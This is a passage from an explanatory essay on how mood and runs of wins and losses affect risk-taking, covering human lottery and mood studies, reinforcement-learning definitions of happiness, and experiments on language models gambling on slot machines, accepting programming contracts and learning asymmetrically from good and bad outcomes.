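Among the 23 people who rated their mood, the ratings predicted whether they accepted the challenge beyond what the stakes and difficulty explained. The quiz did not detectably change people's confidence that they would succeed at the challenge. This matters because someone who does well in a quiz might reasonably, if wrongly, expect to do well at other things that day.

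Another 23 people did the tasks in a scanner, and Vinckier and colleagues estimated their mood from activity in two brain regions instead of asking them to rate it. Between the lowest and highest estimated mood, acceptance rose by only about 4% across all choices, but by about 15% when the stakes and difficulty didn't strongly favor either accepting or declining.

They calculate the value of accepting a challenge as the chance of success times the possible gain, minus the chance of failure times the possible loss, with separate weights on the gain and the loss. If someone has an even chance of winning or losing €3 and both weights are 1, accepting is worth €0. If a good mood moved the weight on gains to 1.1 and the weight on losses to 0.9 (figures invented for illustration), accepting would be worth 1.65 − 1.35, or €0.30, and the person would accept. In the scans, higher activity in the ventromedial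 prefrontal cortex before a choice was associated with a greater weight on gains, and higher activity in the anterior insula with a greater weight on losses. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* found the same pattern using electrodes inside the brains of 30 people.

The two routes differ in how long the bias lasts. In Vinckier and colleagues' account, it should disappear when mood returns to normal. In Eldar and Niv's model, it gets stored in the learned value, so a person who first tried a slot machine in a good mood can go on overrating it long after the mood has passed. An AI agent could in principle have either problem. It could be biased by recent wins in a long conversation, or by an inflated opinion of a supplier that it had saved. Clearing the conversation would fix only the first.

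The larger follow-up, *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues, 2023), tested 102 people twice, two weeks apart. After each quiz question, they chose between a small sure reward and €30 that came with a drawback, such as a 42% risk of losing €10 instead. An algorithm kept adjusting the offers so that people were nearly indifferent between them. This should have made a mood effect easier to see, but it also worked against the effect, because the algorithm improved whichever option a person had been turning down.

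People chose the option with a bigger reward but a drawback 5.1 percentage points more often in good stretches than in bad ones, and the figure was almost identical in both sessions. The effect was about as large when the drawback was a delay, climbing stairs or copying out text in a foreign language as when it was risk. Estimates ranged from 3.4 to 7.3 points, and not all were clearly significant on their own. A good mood may make people keener on big rewards that come with a drawback, including gambles.

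The shift in choices has replicated well, but the mechanism behind it has not. Heerema and colleagues' data were best explained by mood adding a fixed bonus to the costly option, regardless of the sizes of the gain and loss. Vinckier and colleagues had tested that kind of bonus and found it implausible.

However, *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* found that people felt luckier after winning on a wheel of fortune but then bet less than they did after a loss. Because the win and the next bet were part of the same game, people may have wanted to protect their winnings or believed that their luck was due to run out. Either could hide a small effect of mood, so a change in bets after a win isn't enough to infer someone's mood.

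### Lotteries and daily life

The effect looks very small outside the laboratory. Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016), in *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, studied daily sales of New York City lottery games whose prizes and odds stay the same from day to day. For each local sports team, they computed a running average of past results, with a learning rate of 0.1, and treated the difference between a game's result and that average as a prediction error. They did the same for sunshine. They first explored the 2011 sales, then ran one planned analysis on the 2012 sales.

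New Yorkers bought more lottery tickets the day after their teams did better than expected, and fewer after their teams did worse. A sunny day after a run of cloudy ones also raised sales. The effect was specific to New York's own teams and weather, which makes a nationwide cause such as a holiday less likely. Large surprises changed sales by up to 0.5%. On annual sales of about $1.3 billion, that is roughly $18,000 a day citywide, or about a third of a cent per adult.

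Otto and colleagues did not measure mood in this study, and people might buy more tickets on sunny days partly because they go out more. In *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior*, Otto and Eichstaedt (2018) used the language of 5.2 million public tweets to estimate mood. Unexpectedly good local events predicted more positive language, which in turn predicted more lottery gambling per person. This fits the idea that surprises change mood and mood changes gambling, but both links are correlations.

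*Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* (Eldar, Roth and colleagues, 2018) used smartphones to follow a small group of ten people for a week. The participants reported their mood four times a day and played a learning game twice a day while wearing heart and brain-wave sensors. The researchers estimated how clearly each session's brain-wave signal reflected prediction errors. Clearer signals predicted a better mood, about four hours later for a fast learning process and a day later for a slow one.

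This puts reward processing before mood, the reverse of the wheel of fortune experiment. The value people placed on a coin, judged from their choices, varied between sessions, but it was not significantly related to their current mood and did not significantly predict later changes in it. If mood strongly inflated the value of rewards in everyday life, some link should have appeared, though a study of ten people could easily miss it. The study did not measure risk-taking, so it can't show whether a naturally good day makes people take more risks.

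### Happiness as a prediction error in artificial agents

These models use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, so they can be applied to artificial agents without much translation. An early attempt is Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They leave aside whether such agents experience anything and define happiness at one moment as:

happiness = r + d · V(new) − V(old)

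V is the agent's estimate of all future reward, taken before and after the latest event, and d is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The formula gives the *temporal difference error*, a reward prediction error extended to include news about the future. In one example, a calm airline passenger is enjoying a free drink when the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her estimate of future reward has fallen sharply, so the formula implies that she is unhappy on balance.

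Daswani and Leike then split happiness into *luck*, meaning results better than the true average, and *pessimism*, meaning a true average better than the agent believed. A buyer of the sealed crate who knows the odds expects $30, so a $160 profit includes $130 of luck. A buyer who wrongly expects to lose $10 has an error of +$170 after the same profit, of which $130 is luck and $40 is pessimism. After a $100 loss, that buyer's error is −$90, because the $40 of pessimism partly offsets $130 of bad luck. Over many crates, luck averages out and the pessimist's error averages +$40 a crate until learning corrects the expectation. An agent that fully understands its environment has an expected happiness of zero.

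Daswani and Leike tested the definition on the smartphone ratings that Rutledge and colleagues had collected, after combining each player's prediction errors over time with a decay factor. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a similarly decaying sum of rewards without expectations. They call this result inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly the same.

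Each reward prediction error depends on a single step, so it captures less than mood does. A standard reinforcement learner uses the error to update its estimates but doesn't keep a running average of errors that could distort the next reward. Adding that average and a bias f would produce Eldar and Niv's loop in a machine.

Even without the loop, a pessimistic agent can get stuck. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to reach a place where it can receive 2 on every later step. If its starting estimate for the move is even slightly below zero and nothing forces it to explore, it stays put forever and never gets a reward that differs from what it predicted. A slightly optimistic agent makes the move, loses 1 on that step, and then receives 2 on every step.

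## Language models at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine on which players lose money on average. Before each bet, the model read a list of its earlier bets and their results. The experiment can therefore test whether past wins and losses change what a model does, which the happiness ratings left open. Lee and colleagues use "addiction" in the title only for behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, and they don't claim that a model craves anything.

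### The game and its measures

The machine has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar returns 90 cents on average. A model starts with $100 and plays until it stops or runs out of money. Under *fixed betting*, every stake is $10. Under *variable betting*, the model chooses a stake between $5 and $100. The prompt can include any combination of five extra lines: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 50 games with every combination under each betting rule, for a total of 3,200 games per model.

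A model that knows the odds should leave without betting, but one that doesn't has some reason to try a few rounds and learn from the results. Suppose it knows that a win pays triple the stake, and it estimates the win rate by adding one success and one failure to the counts, as in the earlier tool example. After one win its estimate is 2/3, which would make the machine very profitable. After one loss the estimate is 1/3, which is break-even, and after two losses it is 1/4, at which each dollar staked loses 25 cents on average. Learning can therefore justify raising the stake after an early win, but not after a loss, unless the model has reason to think that losses make a win more likely.

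Lee and colleagues base their measures on the *bet-to-balance ratio*, the share of its money that a model stakes in a round:

- Betting aggression is the average ratio over all rounds.
- Loss chasing is the average proportional rise in the ratio from a losing bet to the next bet. If the ratio falls, it counts as zero.
- Extreme betting is the share of rounds in which the model stakes at least half its balance.

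Here is a short invented game:

| Round | Balance | Bet | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.10 | Loss |
| 2 | $90 | $10 | 0.11 | Loss |
| 3 | $80 | $20 | 0.25 | Win |
| 4 | $120 | $30 | 0.25 | Loss |
| 5 | $90 | $60 | 0.67 | Loss, then stops with $30 |

Betting aggression is the average of the five ratios, or about 0.28. Extreme betting is 1/5, or 0.20, because only the last bet was at least half the balance. The player bet again after three of the losses, and the ratio rose by 11%, 125% and 167%. Loss chasing is the average of these increases, or about 1.01. The 11% increase occurred even though the player bet $10 both times, because the balance had fallen from $100 to $90.

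### How often the models went bankrupt

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stakes:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Bet again after first loss, variable bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 99.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 94.8% |
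| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 98.0% |

Bankruptcy alone is weak evidence about the effect of past outcomes, though. In 320 of its 769 bankruptcies under variable betting, Gemini lost everything on its first bet, when it had no history to react to. A player with $100 can also go broke after a single loss if it is allowed to stake the full balance, but needs at least ten losses if each bet is $10.

Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum stake to separate the effect of larger stakes from the effect of being free to choose them. The fixed group had to stake the maximum in every round, and the variable group could stake anything up to it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini at four maximums, with all five extra lines in the prompt. The variable group still went bankrupt more often, by 7 percentage points at a maximum of $10 and 45 points at $70.

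Part of this gap arose because the two GPT models often refused to play when the only possible stake was large. Gemini is the better comparison, since at $70 it played all 50 games with both fixed and variable bets. With fixed bets, it staked about $65 a round, played 2.9 rounds on average, and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With variable bets, it staked less per round, about $48, but played 5.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 62% of games.

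The prompt also made a very large difference, so these experiments don't measure a fixed trait of the models. In the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed for this, bankruptcy under variable betting rose from 11.5% with no extra lines in the prompt to 59% with all five. With the plain prompt, two of the three models in the equal-maximum test never went bankrupt at any maximum.

### Being able to change the stake after a loss

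Variable betting lets a model choose a stake and choose again after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues separated these two freedoms by giving LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, four versions of the game.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake set at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
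| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could change its stake. Its average stake went down, but it went bankrupt more often because it kept playing. Sixteen rounds at $31 add up to nearly $500 in bets, and the average loss on that amount is about $50, half of the starting balance. Raising the maximum stake made no difference, which matters for the use of stake limits as a safeguard.

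This is the strongest result in the paper, but it does not quite show that a loss makes the model reckless. After losing $70, a player under the first rule has $30 left and would have to bet all of it to play another round. A player who can revise the stake can continue by betting $5. The two players therefore face different decisions after the same loss, and stopping is a more obvious choice for the first.

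### Why the ratio rises after both wins and losses

Under variable betting, the bet-to-balance ratio rose by 58% on average after a single loss and by 28% after a single win. Under fixed betting, it rose by 10% after a loss. After a win, the fixed $10 bet is a smaller share of the balance, and this decrease counts as zero.

The mood models predict more risk-taking after wins and less after losses. Lee and colleagues connect their results to two patterns known from human gamblers. *Loss-chasing* means betting more to win back losses. The *house-money effect* means taking more risk with winnings because they don't feel like one's own money. Together, these would increase risk-taking after both wins and losses.

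However, the ratio of bet to balance also rises when the balance falls and the bet stays the same. If a player stakes a share r of its balance, loses, and then bets the same amount again, the ratio goes up by r/(1 − r). That is 11% for a stake of a tenth of the balance and 43% for a stake of three tenths. The average ratio under variable betting was 0.19 higher than under fixed betting, where it must have been around 0.1, so three tenths is a reasonable rough estimate for variable betting. Much of the 58% could therefore appear even if the models didn't raise their bets. Lee and colleagues recognise the problem and describe their measure as one of exposure to risk after a loss.

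Another problem is that counting every fall as zero produces an average rise even when stakes are random. Suppose a player stakes either 10% or 20% of its balance with equal probability, regardless of past results. A quarter of the time, a 20% stake follows a 10% stake, a rise of 100%. All other pairs count as zero, so the average rise is 25% after both wins and losses. The models' 28% after a win is barely higher. The measure also would not show whether a model often cut its stakes after losing, as a mood account would predict.

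So we can't tell from the percentages which pattern the models follow. The decisions to keep playing are more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku bet again after its first loss in 99.7% of the games in which it lost a bet, which would be unlikely if losing made it pessimistic. The models' written reasoning also fits loss-chasing better than mood. After losses, phrases about recovering money were more common under variable betting in five of the six models, by 5 to 18 percentage points. The evidence for a house-money effect is weaker. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had doubled its balance to $200 and then set itself a target of at least $500. Nobody checked the keyword counts against human readers' judgments, and a model's explanation may not be the cause of its bet.

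A fairer test would use matched histories, which are easy to build with this machine. If two players start with $100 and bet $10 a round, one who loses twice and then wins goes to $90, $80 and back to $100. One who wins and then loses twice goes to $120, $110 and back to $100. Both now have the same balance and the same record of one win in three, so a consistent difference in their next bets would come from the order alone.

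There is also some direct evidence that models don't chase losses the way people do. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) starts from the economist Alex Imas's finding that people take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a drop in the price of a share they haven't sold, and less after one that has been settled by a transfer of money. Walsh and Barkett described open and settled outcomes to 25 models and asked each for a bet in the next session. Pooled across the models, large open losses raised the bets, as in people, but larger settled losses raised them too. Open gains lowered the bets, the reverse of the house-money effect. The models gave single answers to described situations, so the results don't rule out house-money behaviour in a game that a model actually plays.

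Schulz and Scheuber (2026) raise a more basic objection in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, which audits 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. They consider the slot machine the closest thing in the language-model literature to an animal experiment, because the model's own results shape what happens next. But half of the prompts hint at hidden patterns, and reasoning that suggests an illusion of control was most common with those prompts. As with the happiness ratings, the model may also just be continuing a familiar kind of story, about a gambler who loses, raises the stakes and loses again. None of the audited studies of models trained on text ruled this out.

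This objection matters less when an agent has real money, since the money is lost either way. But it matters a lot for predicting where else the behaviour would appear, because a model that acts out a casino story may behave quite differently when ordering stock for a shop.

### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues also ran an investment game in which a model can leave safely or choose one of three losing gambles. In the version for the two models with public weights, LLaMA and Gemma, a dollar has a 10% chance of becoming $9, a 25% chance of becoming $3.60 or a 50% chance of becoming $1.80. Each gamble loses 10 cents per dollar on average, but their standard deviations are $2.70, $1.56 and $0.90, respectively. Because the average loss is the same, a preference among these gambles shows risk-taking in the strict sense, unlike a bankruptcy rate.

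Asking a model to set its own goal roughly doubled the average bankruptcy rate across the six models, from about 19% to 36%. The share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. An instruction to maximise reward had no such effect on bankruptcy. Results varied widely between models, and bankruptcy barely changed in Gemma. Many GPT replies hit their length limit before stating a final decision, so the data on which gambles those models chose are unreliable.

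This is mainly an effect of the prompt, but the goals can also carry a past outcome forward. Models raised their explicitly stated targets during play in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt, and almost never without it. If a model raises its target after a win, it has a new reason to keep betting, and it sees that target again in the next round. The target would then be an outcome-history state that the model wrote itself. Confirming this would require checking whether the increases follow wins, which the overall rate doesn't show.

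### Reading and changing the models' activations

Researchers can also access the activations of LLaMA and Gemma. Lee and colleagues trained *probes*, which estimate a quantity from the activations at the moment of decision. After the researchers removed the influence of balance and round number, the probes explained 17% of the variation in betting aggression in Gemma and 11% in LLaMA. For loss chasing, they explained 6% in Gemma and 11% in LLaMA. These signals are real but too weak to predict a single bet with any confidence.

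They then tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changes. They built the direction by comparing rounds where a model bet unusually boldly for its balance and round number with rounds when it bet unusually cautiously. Adding the direction raised the bets in both models, and removing it lowered the average ratio from 0.066 to 0.028 in Gemma and from 0.211 to 0.159 in LLaMA.

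The direction that Lee and colleagues' main probe relied on did not change the bets. They conclude that a model uses different directions to represent risk and to choose how much to bet. This may overstate the difference, because adding the direction from a simpler probe for the same quantity, fitted to Gemma's raw activations, did change the bets. However, that test did not include random directions for comparison.

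The direction that successfully changed betting was derived from large and small bets, so it controls bet size and needn't hold any record of past luck. These results therefore don't establish that the model has a mood. Adding the direction raised Gemma's bets somewhat more after a loss than after a win, which is the closest result to a history effect. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett found a direction that does describe the past. It distinguished settled from open outcomes in 91% of matched pairs, but adding or subtracting it left the median bet unchanged.

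### GPT-4.1 as a rich, middling and poor gambler

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's view of a slot machine changes as results come in. GPT-4.1 played as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. A win paid double the stake. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. A third started at 40% and rose by five percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. The prompt never identified the machine, and a session could last up to 50 rounds.

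The persona had by far the largest effect on how long the model played. The rich gambler played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. This is unsurprising, because the rich persona was instructed to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks.

In each round the model also rated the risk from 0 to 100. For the poor persona, the correlation between these ratings and the round number was only 0.032, and Dubedy concludes that the model hardly updates its beliefs. The correlation is weak evidence for this because it pools all three machines. A good learner would rate the risk higher over time on the 35% machine and lower on a better one, so the two trends could cancel out.

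The fairness ratings are better evidence. They averaged 60 out of 100 for the 50% machine and 54 for the 35% machine, so GPT-4.1 learned only a little. Over 50 rounds, these machines produce 25 and 17.5 wins on average, a gap of about two standard deviations. A careful observer would still have some doubt then, but should lean clearly towards one answer. GPT-4.1 chose "uncertain" in 93% of rounds on the 35% machine.

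GPT-4.1 also rated the third machine almost the same as the 35% one (55 against 54). After three losses in a row, the third machine wins 55% of the time and a bet becomes profitable. Betting more after losses on this machine would therefore be justified learning, but GPT-4.1 showed little sign of detecting the pattern. The poor persona's bets stayed about the same after wins and losses.

The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses. Mood could explain this difference, but there are more ordinary explanations. Two wins at $25 raise a balance of $500 to $550, so a player who always stakes 5% would then bet $27.50. A player who doesn't know the odds could also take wins as evidence of a good machine and bet more.

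The model also picked an emotion label each round, but these labels explain little about its decisions. On the 35% machine alone, the poor persona called itself both cautious and risk-seeking in the same round 302 times. Dubedy interprets the labels as narration added after the decision. That order is a guess, because the label and the decision came in the same reply. Still, caution clearly doesn't prevent risk-seeking, since the model reported both together so often.

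### Models of 2026

All of these models are small or old by now, and Lee and colleagues leave larger, frontier models to future work. Their results suggest that better reasoning would help. When they told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately was best, LLaMA's bankruptcy rate under variable betting fell from 82% to 47%, and Gemini's fell from 32% to 2%.

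Newer models seem to do this calculation unprompted. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, well below its expected value of 10, while GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers varied more with the wording. A model that simply maximises expected value would never bet on the slot machine. But these were single gambles with no earlier wins or losses, so they don't test whether a run of losses would change the models' choices.

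The nearest test of that is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which had five models bet on football through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, five times each. The benchmark is named after the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of a balance to stake. If a bet wins with probability p and earns b dollars of profit per dollar staked, the share is (bp − (1 − p))/b. For the slot machine this is (2 × 0.3 − 0.7)/2, or −0.05, so a Kelly bettor would not bet. A Kelly bettor whose estimate of the odds stays the same keeps staking the same share after wins and losses. If it learns from losses that its predictions are poor, it should stake a smaller share.

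The strongest models reduced their bets in only a few runs. After a series of losses, one run of Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% of the Kelly amount to 15%. A run of GPT-5.4 decided that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. This is the opposite of loss-chasing, and it was probably justified, since every model lost money on average. Six of the 25 runs, all by the three weaker models, ended in bankruptcy. Grady and colleagues blame bad predictions and badly executed staking plans more than any urge to win money back. One run of Kimi K2.5 staked 98% of its remaining money by accident.

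Reacting too little to past outcomes also remains a problem in more recent models. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-6 Astra was buying produce to sell and was out of broccoli for seven days in a row. It recorded the shortage in its notes but kept ordering far less than its suppliers offered, and was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

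## Models that take or refuse work after successes and failures

An agent that does paid work has to decide which jobs to turn down, and its own record is some of the best evidence for that decision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of programming contracts to test whether they learn from their record. A failed contract, unlike a loss at a slot machine with known odds, gives a model information about its own limits, so it can be justified in changing its behaviour afterwards.

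### The contract experiment

Each contract is for a short piece of Python code. Correct code earns $1 and incorrect code costs $1. The model first states its chance of success, then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and finds out whether it passed the tests. If it declines, it gets no money and no feedback. A run has nine contracts, and the earlier ones stay in the model's context.

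Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable. They gave these sequences to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, replacing a few tasks for two models released later. A model that accepts every contract or declines every contract breaks even on average. A model with perfect judgment would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

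Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its predicted chance of success, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved their profits considerably, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still overestimated their chances of success at the ninth contract.

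Sonnet 3.5 earned more by being more selective, not by getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. In an example with invented figures, a model that accepts 97% of the tasks it can solve and 85% of those it can't earns (0.97 − 0.85)/2, or 6 cents per contract offered. If it instead accepts 66% and 34% respectively, it earns 16 cents, with roughly the same ability to tell the tasks apart.

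Some remaining overconfidence would be reasonable after so few contracts. Suppose a model starts with the confidence it would have after eight successes and two failures, and so estimates an 80% chance of success. After four more successes and four more failures, its estimate should fall to 12/18, or 67%. But GPT-4.1's estimate barely moved, which is hard to justify unless its initial confidence was based on much more evidence than the ten outcomes in this example.

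The prompt also told the models that failing a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more judicious in future. Sonnet 3.5 may partly have been following this instruction, but GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident despite it.

These results are averages over all the sequences, so they don't show whether a model with an unlucky start became too cautious. The design would allow a test of this, because in 140 of the 512 sequences the first eight contracts contain exactly four solvable tasks, in 70 different orders. If a model accepted all eight, its records in these sequences would differ only in order. If it then accepted the ninth contract more often after some orders than others, that would be path dependence. An overly cautious model could also get stuck that way, like the pessimistic agent that Daswani and Leike describe.

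### Separating belief from attitude to risk

A model can decline more work because it expects to fail more often, or because it has become less willing to risk a loss. Barkan and colleagues distinguish these causes by comparing each decision with the chance of success the model just stated.

They first group the decisions by the model's profit at the time, from −$8 to +$8. Within each group, they look for the threshold that best separates accepted contracts from declined ones. A model that only maximises expected profit should have a threshold of 50%. The models' choices followed a threshold quite consistently, which suggests that their stated beliefs were connected to those choices.

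The thresholds also reveal how much a model values each additional dollar. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, u(w), where w is profit so far. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

We can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with no profit has a threshold of 70%, then 0.7 + 0.3 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. This model weights losing a dollar more than twice as heavily as gaining one. Repeating the calculation at other profit levels gives the rest of the function.

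All the models were risk-averse at every profit level, which explains how a modest fall in confidence could have a large effect on Sonnet 3.5's decisions. If most of a model's estimates of its chance of success lie between 70% and 80%, and it accepts work only above a threshold of 75%, lowering every estimate by five points makes it decline nearly everything in that range. Risk aversion also partly made up for overconfidence, since a threshold above 50% is useful when the estimates are too high.

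Most models were less risk-averse once they had lost more than $2. This could be a weak form of the human tendency to take more risk when behind. Past losses would then lower both the model's confidence and the confidence it requires to accept a contract, with opposite effects on whether it takes the work. But the analysis groups decisions by profit and not by contract number, so it can't rule out that experience alone changed the threshold somewhat.

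Another weakness is that the models gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so they could have picked an estimate to match the decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the two in separate phases. Gemma 27B's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would decline to answer in the second, with a threshold of about 39%. So it's reasonable to treat confidence and the threshold for acting on it as separate quantities, at least in that model.

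### Overconfidence in newer agents

Clear feedback seems to matter. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models worked on longer programming jobs and estimated their chance of success after every step, but got no verdict until the end. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and their confidence rose gradually even on jobs they eventually failed.

Overconfidence remains common in 2026. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report agents that predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success before attempting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. These are errors in the models' starting estimates, so neither result shows how well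 the models would learn from a string of failures.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used a separate estimate based on past experience to rank agents' attempts by how likely they were to be right. Discarding the lowest-ranked 10% raised accuracy among the rest by 4.8 percentage points on average. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on the AppWorld benchmark, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

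A model can fail half its contracts and remain optimistic if it learns more from successes than from failures. The standard way to describe this is to give a learner two learning rates. With V for the expected reward and δ for the prediction error, the update is:

V ← V + α⁺δ when δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ when δ is negative

For a bet with an equal chance of +1 and −1, the true average is zero. A win raises V by α⁺(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by α⁻(1 + V). V stops drifting when these are equal, at:

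V = (α⁺ − α⁻) / (α⁺ + α⁻)

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, this is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. At that point a win raises V by 0.3 × 0.5 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 1.5. Both equal 0.15. Individual results still push V up and down, but it keeps returning to 0.5. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves a general version of this result.

A model that accepts every contract faces the same kind of bet each time. Its estimated payoff would become 50 cents per contract, as if it succeeded 75% of the time. Barkan and colleagues did not estimate learning rates, so this is only one possible explanation for GPT-4.1's persistent confidence.

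Learning at different rates from good and bad surprises also affects risk-taking. With the same two rates, the shop's sealed crate would come to seem worth $95 instead of $30. The plain crate, whose value is always as expected, would stay at $30. If the rates were swapped, the sealed crate would seem worth −$35. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes earlier research in which people who learned more from bad surprises behaved in a more risk-averse way. In *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) build a theory of depression on this kind of lasting pessimism.

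This optimism is stable, whereas optimism caused by mood depends on the agent's sequence of wins and losses. Suppose a lucky and an unlucky copy of an agent both learn at a rate of 0.3 after wins and 0.1 after losses, and then keep taking the same fair bet. The gap between their expectations shrinks by a fifth per bet on average, so only about 11% of it remains after ten bets. Both copies end up too optimistic by the same amount.

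An agent can also be optimistic before it has any record. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models consistently leaned towards good outcomes in their probability judgments. The other two, both frontier models from Anthropic, leaned towards bad outcomes. To tell whether past successes made an agent optimistic, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with a copy that was unlucky, or at least with one that has no record.

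### When the choice is the model's own

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) estimated both learning rates for Claude v1.3, a very early Claude model. The model made 24 visits to each of four imaginary casinos, each time choosing between two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The learning rate averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a larger gap than in people. At these rates, a machine that pays out a quarter of the time would eventually seem worth about 37 cents a play, three times its true value of 12.5 cents.

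The bias depended on who had made the choice. In a version that also showed what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from good news about the machine it had chosen and more from bad news about the one it had rejected. In another version, some lines of the history said that "someone else" had played. The model learned equally from good and bad surprises in those lines, but it still learned more from good surprises than bad ones in its own plays (0.35 against 0.08).

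*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) similarly found that, on ordinary questions, models tended to stick with their first answer after receiving advice, but not when that answer was attributed to another model. An agent might therefore learn differently from the same business records depending on whether the decisions in them are attributed to it or to a predecessor.

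Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks to earn as much as possible in these games, and the networks developed the same biases. This may be because favouring news that confirms a choice exaggerates the difference between options, which, according to *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, can help a player whose choices are somewhat random.

But unequal learning can also make early luck last. Suppose one option wins 60% of the time and the other 40%, the player sees both results, and it gives twice as much weight to results that confirm its preference as to results that contradict it. If the player prefers the better option, its estimated win rates settle near 75% for that option and 25% for the other. If a lucky start leads it to prefer the worse option, they settle near 57% for that option and 43% for the better one. So the player tends to stick with its mistake,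 and this path dependence doesn't require mood.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* reports similar behaviour. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 made 100 choices in each of 200 runs between two options that both gave a reward 25% of the time. At the least random setting, they chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After a loss, they switched only 3% to 9% of the time. Sticking with one option did not reduce their expected reward here, as the options were equally good. The estimated learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22, and the models nearly always picked the option with the higher estimated value, so a small early lead was hard to reverse.

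A habit of repeating choices can also be mistaken for optimistic learning, because a player who repeats a choice after a loss seems to have ignored the loss. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found that people's apparent tendency to learn more from good news than bad disappeared once the model allowed learning rates to change during the task, and the data couldn't settle which model was better. The learning rates of 0.87 and 0.10 describe Claude v1.3's choices well, but they don't prove that it processed good and bad news differently.

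### Reacting to the latest outcome

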